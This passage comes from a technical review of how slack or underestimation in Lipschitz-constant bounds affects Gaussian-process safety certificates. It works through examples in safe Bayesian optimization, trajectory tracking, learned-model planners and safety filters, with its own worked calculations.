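| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | not run |

The range of length scales did at least as well as the alternatives on every data set, and much better on the robot arm. This is good evidence that the lower limits make the standard deviation a more accurate measure of the error. But the experiments don't test the theorem, because they used β = 2 instead of the theorem's multiplier. In the paper's notation, β = 2 sets the bound at √2 standard deviations, which the error would exceed 16 percent of the time even if the Gaussian prediction were perfectly calibrated.

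The formula for the failure rate also compares noisy test outputs with the model's uncertainty about the noise-free function, so some of the failures may be due to measurement noise. This could explain why the failure rates for Boston house prices rise with more data, since more data reduces the model's uncertainty but not the noise.

The idea works better for the Lipschitz constant than for the prediction error. By the stretching argument, a bound calculated with the shortest plausible length scale and the largest plausible signal standard deviation covers every isotropic squared exponential prior within the limits. It does not involve γ or ‖y‖. The total failure probability is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the limits and the Lipschitz bound.

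More recent work mostly keeps the kernel fixed. Sangeerth and colleagues describe the usual practice in 2026 as setting the parameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood, then holding them constant while calculating the bounds. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the noise assumption but still requires a known kernel and a known B.

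In their formulas, a weaker assumption about the noise can greatly increase the multiplier on the noise term. For a grid of 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 5.1 if the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and 447 if the user knows only the variance of the noise.

### Slack as insurance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls its error bounds "conservative enough to capture the true function with high probability". That is true when the assumptions behind the bounds hold. Conservative bounds also seem to protect against misspecified kernels, but expecting this protection means relying on their looseness to cover cases where the assumptions fail.

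The one-input example gives this argument some support. Theorem 3.2 remains valid there until the fitted length scale is about ten times too long, while Rice's formula has no margin for error. An engineer who trusts the fit only to within a factor of three is therefore better off using the loose theorem than the sharp formula with the same fitted parameters.

But the size of this protection does not depend on how uncertain the fit is. If the interval is 1,000 length scales long instead of 10, Theorem 3.2 tolerates a 38-fold error in ℓ instead of a tenfold one, only because its proof handles long intervals badly. A user who switches to the 2021 corollary on the longer interval loses most of that tolerance without learning anything more about the function. And δ = 0.01 still applies only when the parameters are right. To state a level of protection, the user would need the probability that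 the fit is wrong by more than the slack can absorb, which Theorem 3.2 does not give.

Users also tend to replace loose bounds with smaller values. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, earlier implementations of SafeOpt, a family of safe optimization algorithms, replaced the proved multiplier with a constant, usually 2, and lost the safety guarantees. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) raises the same concern about constant multipliers in control. These examples concern error bounds, but an engineer who finds a Lipschitz bound of 112 unusable would also be tempted to substitute a smaller value, which would have neither a proof nor the safety margin of the loose bound.

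It is better to account for error in the length scale explicitly. Suppose the data show, with 99 percent probability, that the length scale in the one-input example is at least 0.5, and s is known to be 1. Rice's formula at ℓ = 0.5 gives a Lipschitz bound of 7.5, about twice the 3.56 for a known length scale of 1. The total probability that this bound fails is at most 2 percent, even if the fitted length scale is up to twice the true one. Theorem 3.2 at ℓ = 1 gives a bound of 112 but no failure probability that accounts for error in the length scale.

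Even this assumes that some squared exponential prior describes the function. It would not have helped with the function that switches at x₂ = 0, because measurements from the upper half alone indicate a small signal standard deviation. Only measurements from the lower half, or outside knowledge that the switch exists, could correct that estimate.

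## How slack in the bound changes a safety margin

A Lipschitz bound L that is ten times too large may widen a safety margin by 5 percent or leave a controller with no certificate, depending on the formula that turns L into a margin. Some formulas use only the logarithm of L, some divide by L, some raise L to a power, and some work only if L is below 1. Numbers without a named source are our own calculations.

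### A logarithmic effect on the error bound

The posterior standard deviation σ(x) applies to one point at a time, but a controller that may visit any state needs a uniform error bound, which holds at all points at once. Lederer and colleagues derived one in 2019 using an imaginary grid. Every point in the domain lies within a distance τ, the grid constant, of some grid point, and the number of grid points is the covering number M(τ).

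At a single grid point, the error exceeds √β·σ(x) with probability at most exp(−β/2). Setting β = 2 ln(M(τ)/δ) therefore keeps the total failure probability over the grid at or below δ. Between a grid point and a neighbouring x, f changes by at most L(f)τ and the prediction μ by at most L(μ)τ. The standard deviation changes by at most some amount ω_σ(τ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every x in the domain,

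|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β·σ(x) + (L(μ) + L(f))τ + √β·ω_σ(τ).

The grid exists only in the proof, and nobody has to measure or compute anything at its points, so τ can be as small as the user likes. If the bound on L(f) is too large by a slack factor κ, dividing τ by κ cancels the excess. With d inputs, this multiplies the number of grid points by κᵈ, which adds only 2d ln κ to β.

On a square with sides of length 10 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier √β is about 8.6 for τ = 10⁻⁶ and 9.6 for τ = 10⁻⁸. Making τ 100 times smaller to offset a Lipschitz bound that is 100 times too large therefore raises the multiplier by 12 percent. With ten input dimensions, it rises from about 18.5 to 20.8, or 13 percent. This is why Lederer and colleagues call the slack in their constant, which is 10 to 100 times too large, "not crucial".

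The term with the two Lipschitz constants affects the margin less than the other terms do. Suppose the GP has s = ℓ = 1 and 81 measurements with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At τ = 10⁻⁸, the Lipschitz term is below 0.00001, even with the loose value of 223 that Theorem 3.2 gives for this square. The last term, which contains ω_σ(τ), adds about 0.1, because the paper's formula for ω_σ(τ) can give 0.01.

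Almost all of that last term can be avoided. σ(x) is the standard deviation of the residual f − μ, so between two points it can change by no more than the standard deviation of the residual's change, which is at most sτ/ℓ. This limit reduces the last term to about 10⁻⁷ and allows a much coarser grid. If L(f − μ) is at most 4.7, the sharper value for the same square, then τ = 0.001 gives a multiplier of 6.8, and the other terms total only 0.01. If the bound is 223 instead, keeping those terms at 0.01 requires a finer grid, which raises the multiplier to 7.6.

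Even 6.8 is larger than necessary, because the proof does not use the correlation between errors at neighbouring grid points. The same formula gives a multiplier of 3.0 for a single point, and the expected Euler characteristic gives about 4.2 for the whole square before any data arrive. At τ = 10⁻⁸, the multiplier is 9.6, more than twice the 4.2, and a better Lipschitz constant would barely reduce it.

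### From the error bound to a tracking error

Lederer and colleagues use the error bound to certify a controller that follows a reference trajectory. The system's acceleration is f(x) + u, where f is unknown and u is the control input. The controller cancels the predicted f(x) and adds feedback on the position error e₁ and velocity error e₂. Their combination r = λe₁ + e₂ then changes at the rate

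f(x) − μ(x) − k·r,

where k and λ are positive gains. Whenever k|r| exceeds the model error, r shrinks. If η bounds the model error, |r| therefore settles at or below η/k. A 12 percent larger error bound makes this limit 12 percent larger too.

The 2019 theorem's step from the limit on r to a limit on the full tracking error is wrong. According to the theorem, the norm of the tracking error falls to at most η/(k√(λ² + 1)). But if the model error stays constant at η, the position error settles at η/(kλ), which is larger. For λ = 1, the value in the paper's simulations, it is 1.41 times the stated maximum.

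The 2021 paper by Lederer and colleagues avoids the mistake by using a Lyapunov function, a measure of the total tracking error that must decrease whenever the error is large enough. This step also adds slack. With that paper's gains of k = 4 and λ = 2, a uniform model error bound η gives a position error limit of about 0.23η, although no model error of size η can cause a position error above 0.14η in the long run. The Lyapunov step loosens the limit more here than a hundredfold slack in L(f) does.

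Both papers test the controller only in simulation. In the 2019 test, the certified region around the reference is much smaller near the measurements than elsewhere. The tracking error also grows where the certified region is large, so the bound indicates where the controller performs badly. In the 2021 test, increasing the number of measurements from 4 to 10,000 shrinks both the bound and the tracking error.

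The 1 percent failure probability explains very little of why these tracking bounds are conservative, though Lederer and colleagues give it as at least part of the reason. In the 2019 example, accepting a failure probability of 50 percent would lower √β only from 9.6 to 9.2, because the size of the grid dominates the logarithm.

Both papers also simulate a robot arm with two joints. Each simulation uses 81 measurements, taken from a region covering 1 percent of the four-dimensional domain in the first paper and 5 percent in the second. The arm stays within the certified area, which supports the overall method. But both simulations assume that L(f) is known, so they provide no evidence about the effect of a loose Lipschitz bound.

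### Certified regions in safe optimization

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a controller, for example, without testing any setting whose performance f falls below a threshold h. The search starts from a few settings known to be safe. If the GP gives a lower bound l(x) at a safe setting x, the algorithm certifies every x′ for which

l(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

The certified radius around x is (l(x) − h)/L, where l(x) is the lower confidence bound at x, h is the safety threshold and L is the bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies the same rule to robot tuning with several safety constraints, using one global L. If L is κ times larger than the true constant, the radius shrinks by a factor of κ and the certified volume by a factor of κᵈ, where d is the number of parameters. With three controller parameters, an L that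 is ten times too large makes the certified volume a thousand times smaller.

When each test certifies a smaller region, covering the same distance takes more tests. Suppose f falls linearly toward the threshold at its steepest rate, L, and measurements have no noise. With the exact L, a single test certifies everything up to the threshold. With slack κ, each test certifies only a fraction 1/κ of the remaining distance. Covering 90 percent of the distance then takes 22 tests for κ = 10 and 230 for κ = 100.

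In this example, the search eventually gets close to the threshold. In general, SafeOpt aims for the best setting in the largest reachable safe set, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes as the result of repeating the expansion until it adds nothing new. If the settings vary continuously, any valid L, however loose, leads to essentially the same reachable set.

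SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings, so a loose L can stop the expansion completely. To certify a neighbour a distance g away, the lower bound must exceed the threshold by at least Lg. In the earlier one-input example, with s = 1, an interval of length 10 and settings spaced 0.1 apart, a margin of 0.36 is enough when L = 3.56. With L = 112, from Theorem 3.2, the margin must be at least 11.2, which a function with a signal standard deviation of 1 practically never reaches. The convergence theorem remains true because it guarantees only the best setting in the reachable set, which here never grows beyond the initial settings.

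*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the same objection, calling a worst-case constant fixed in advance "typically very large, and prohibitive for expansion". Its method measures where the result is most informative about the new setting, and adapts to the function's local smoothness. SafeOpt instead reduces the uncertainty at an old setting and extrapolates from there with a fixed L.

Another option is to certify x′ directly if its own lower bound l(x′) is at least h. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) starts with the points certified this way and adds those that a known Lipschitz constant can certify. A loose L then adds fewer points but doesn't remove any that were certified directly. But both certificates rely on the GP's lower bound, so neither guarantees safety if that bound is false.

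### Safety from the Lipschitz bound alone

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when the lower bound is false but L is nearly exact. They generated a function with known RKHS norm and set L to 1.1 times its steepest slope on a fine grid. They then ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with each of three multipliers for the posterior standard deviation:

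| Multiplier in the GP's lower bound | Runs with an unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
|---|---:|
| Constant 2, a common choice in practice | 2,862 |
| Proved formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Proved formula with a norm of 2.5, which is too small | 1,338 |

With the failure probability for the proved formula set at 1 percent, up to about 100 unsafe runs would be acceptable. A good Lipschitz constant did not protect the search from a bad lower bound. The simulation used only one function, so the failure rates themselves may not carry over to other problems.

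Their alternative, LoSBO, removes the GP from the safety rule. It assumes that the measurement noise never exceeds a known E. After a measurement y at x, it certifies x′ if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

The true value f(x) is at least y − E, and f falls by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least y − E − L‖x − x′‖. This guarantee holds in every run, not just with high probability. A GP still chooses which certified setting to test next, but a poor model can only waste tests, not invalidate the guarantee.

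LoSBO therefore depends entirely on L and E. Fiedler and colleagues argue that control engineers can judge both more easily than an RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimates from measured slopes, because those measurements would already have to be safe. They also reject the prior-based constants of Lederer and colleagues, because SafeOpt treats f as fixed, not as a random draw.

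The argument is persuasive when physics gives a bound within a factor of about two of the true Lipschitz constant. It is weaker if the engineer's only safe guess is fifty times too large, because LoSBO's certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Fiedler and colleagues similarly warn that a very conservative value for the RKHS norm can leave the search stuck.

The noise assumption is also a limitation, because Gaussian noise has no maximum and E can only be a level that the noise rarely exceeds. If E is three standard deviations, there is a 13 percent probability that at least one of 100 measurements will overstate f by more than E. Raising E to four standard deviations lowers that probability to 0.3 percent but shrinks the certified radius. Repeating a measurement does not lower E, whereas a GP would average the results and reduce its uncertainty.

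Fiedler and colleagues report that LoSBO performed well compared with other SafeOpt algorithms on synthetic functions. They have not proved that it explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that in some cases it does not. Their 2025 summary lists the tuning of an automotive tracking controller as ongoing work.

Other researchers have used SafeOpt variants on real robots and a particle accelerator. These results are encouraging for safe optimization in general, but they are not evidence for a Lipschitz certificate, because the variant most popular in robotics uses a heuristic error bound instead of a Lipschitz constant.

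### Checking stability on a grid

The grid in the error bound is imaginary and takes no computation, but some certificates require a computer to check every point of a grid. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses such a grid to check that a Lyapunov function decreases from one time step to the next, which proves that the system moves toward its target. At every grid point, the decrease must exceed a constant times the grid spacing, and that constant grows with the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

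If the bound on the Lipschitz constant is κ times too large, the grid spacing must be κ times smaller, and a grid in d dimensions needs κᵈ times as many cells. Suppose the function decreases by 0.1 per step, its Lipschitz constant is 5, and the domain is a square with sides of length 10. The spacing can then be 0.02, which gives 250,000 cells. A bound ten times too large raises this to 25 million, which a computer can still handle. With four state variables instead of two, the same slack raises the number of cells from 6 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹⁴.

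Near the target the decrease approaches zero, so no grid spacing is fine enough there. The check must leave out a small region around the target, and for a fixed grid that region grows with κ. The certificate then guarantees only that the system ends up inside a larger region.

### Errors that compound over time

Slack is far more damaging when a controller predicts several steps ahead without correcting its course. Suppose the model's error in a single step is at most ε. After n steps the predicted and true states may already differ by eₙ, and the dynamics can stretch that difference by a factor of L before the next step adds its own error. So

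eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + ε.

Starting from no error, this gives

eₙ ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

For ε = 0.01, the results are:

| L | Error bound after ten steps | Steps before the bound exceeds 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 4 |
| 11 | 26 million | 1 |

If the true Lipschitz constant is 1.1, a slack factor of 1.4 raises the estimate to roughly 1.5 and makes the ten-step error bound seven times larger. A slack factor of 10 raises the estimate to 11 and makes the error bound useless after one step. The number of steps over which the bound is useful shrinks more slowly than the error bound grows, but a controller that can predict only one step ahead cannot plan around an obstacle.

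If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the prediction runs. But if the true L is 0.9, a slack factor of 1.12 puts the bound on L above 1, and the bound can no longer guarantee this limit on the error.

The recursion works with either L(f) or L(μ), provided that the error limit ε holds along the relevant trajectory. Using L(μ) is a partial remedy, because a certificate computed from a neural network's weights can then replace the bound on the unknown dynamics. The growth rate no longer depends on the uncertainty about f, though ε still does.

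### A planner that needs a constant below 1

Knuth and colleagues avoid the compounding by correcting the state after every step. Their planner only uses a learned model near its training data, in a trusted region made of balls of radius r around the training points. In that region, the earlier bound on the error at untested inputs limits the one-step error to

ε = L(f − μ)·b + e,

where b is the largest distance to the nearest training point and e is the largest training error. If a feedback correction exists at every step, the true system stays within ε of the plan, and a plan that keeps at least ε away from all obstacles is safe.

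The true next state can land up to ε away from the planned one, so the planner must keep a margin of ε inside the trusted region. Each ball therefore has to be larger than the error, r > ε. Since b can be as large as r, a sufficient condition is

r > e/(1 − L(f − μ)).

With e = 0.1 and L(f − μ) = 0.1, the radius has to exceed 0.11. An estimated constant that is five times too large raises that minimum to 0.2, and one that is nine times too large raises it to 1.0. At ten times, the estimate reaches 1, no radius is large enough, and the algorithm returns a failure.

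Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a two-dimensional system, a quadrotor with six state variables, and a robot arm with seven joints. We divided 1 by each estimated constant to find how much more slack the certificate could tolerate:

| Simulated test | Estimated L(f − μ) | Extra slack that reaches 1 | Guaranteed tracking error | Worst tracking error | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
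| Two-dimensional system | 0.118 | 8.5 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 70 |
| Quadrotor, no obstacles | 0.216 | 4.6 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 100 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 0.088 | 11 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 25 |
| Arm with obstacles | 0.166 | 6.0 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 20 |

A tenfold slack, at the low end of what Lederer and colleagues found for their own constant, would invalidate three of the four certificates. The common shortcut L(f − μ) ≤ L(f) + L(μ) could not work for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's next state is its current state plus a small change, so L(f) and L(μ) are each at least 1 and their sum is at least 2, however accurate the model is. A planner of this kind therefore needs a direct bound on L(f − μ), the Lipschitz constant of the model's error.

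No run exceeded its guaranteed tracking error. The quadrotor avoided obstacles in 500 planned paths, and the arm did so in 20. The arm's 20 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. A comparison planner that ignored the trusted region did much worse, with an average tracking error of 8.7 on the two-dimensional system and 10.6 on the quadrotor. That planner dropped all the checks at once, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the Lipschitz constant from the benefit of staying close to the training data.

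Slack can also void the certificate through the feedback correction, which requires solving for a control input when the learned dynamics are known only approximately at the true state. The planner must allow for a correction whose size grows with ε and with two Lipschitz constants of the learned model. For the quadrotor, this allowance is at least 1.3 under the published formula, although the training inputs all lie between −1 and 1.

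This also leaves a gap in the proof. The planner checks that a ball of radius ε around each planned state and input lies in the trusted region, but the corrected input can lie outside that ball. In the quadrotor simulations the actual corrections were probably around 0.1, less than ε = 0.134, so the gap is unlikely to have mattered there.

### When no safe input exists

A safety filter has a similar limit. It sits between a controller and the system, and changes the controller's input only when that input might lead out of the safe set. Under model uncertainty, the filter has to choose an input that is safe for every model within the error bound, and sometimes no such input exists.

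Suppose a state x must stay at or below 1 and changes at the rate f(x) + u, where the input u can range from −2 to 2. At the limit x = 1, the learned model predicts f = 1 with an error of at most η. The filter must choose u so that 1 + η + u is at most zero. Since u cannot go below −2, this is possible only if η is at most 1.

The effect of a loose Lipschitz bound on the filter again depends on where η comes from. If η comes from the distance to the nearest measurement, the error's true Lipschitz constant is 0.5, and we neglect the training error, the filter needs a measurement within a distance of 2. With tenfold slack, it needs one within 0.2, which in three dimensions takes about a thousand times as many measurements. If η comes from the GP error bound instead, hundredfold slack lowers the largest acceptable σ(x) only from 0.116 to 0.104.

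*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions on the available data under which such a filter always has a safe input. When these conditions don't hold, the designer needs a fallback, such as a backup controller or the input that violates the constraint least. Using the least-violating input keeps the system running but gives up the guarantee.

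### Too large or too small

Overestimating L requires more tests, data or computing time, and may leave no certified action. An underestimate can produce a false certificate. A larger value is not always the safer choice, because the harm from an underestimate also depends on the formula that uses L.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant L(f) hardly affects the GP error bound, because L(f) is multiplied by τ. In the 2021 test with the function that switches at x₂ = 0, τ was 10⁻⁸, so assuming L(f) = 0 instead of the true 400 would have understated the error by only 0.000004. A bad prior can make both L and σ wrong, but only the wrong σ significantly affects this bound. A much larger L would not have prevented the failures in that test.

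In SafeOpt and LoSBO, underestimating L can lead directly to an unsafe test. If the assumed L is half the true one, the certified radius is twice what it should be. At that distance, f can be as far below the threshold as the lower bound at the tested point was above it. This happens only if f falls at its steepest rate the whole way, so most tests would turn out better.

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, as SafeOpt does, so that the safe set never shrinks. This prevents later uncertainty from removing settings that are safe, but a setting certified by mistake also stays certified, even if later data suggest that it is unsafe.

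The planner of Knuth and colleagues had little room for an underestimate in two of its tests. A guaranteed error 8 percent smaller would have been false in the worst run on the two-dimensional system, as would one 4 percent smaller for the arm with obstacles. The guarantees were therefore not very conservative in these tests, which is good for performance, but small underestimates of the constants could make them false.

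How to balance the two risks depends on how serious a failure would be. Fiedler and colleagues distinguish applications where a violation could destroy a robot or harm a patient from those where a crash is just an unsuccessful run. Where crashes are tolerable, a smaller L can be reasonable, because faster exploration may be worth a few of them. In the dangerous applications, the user cannot find a good L by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first test.
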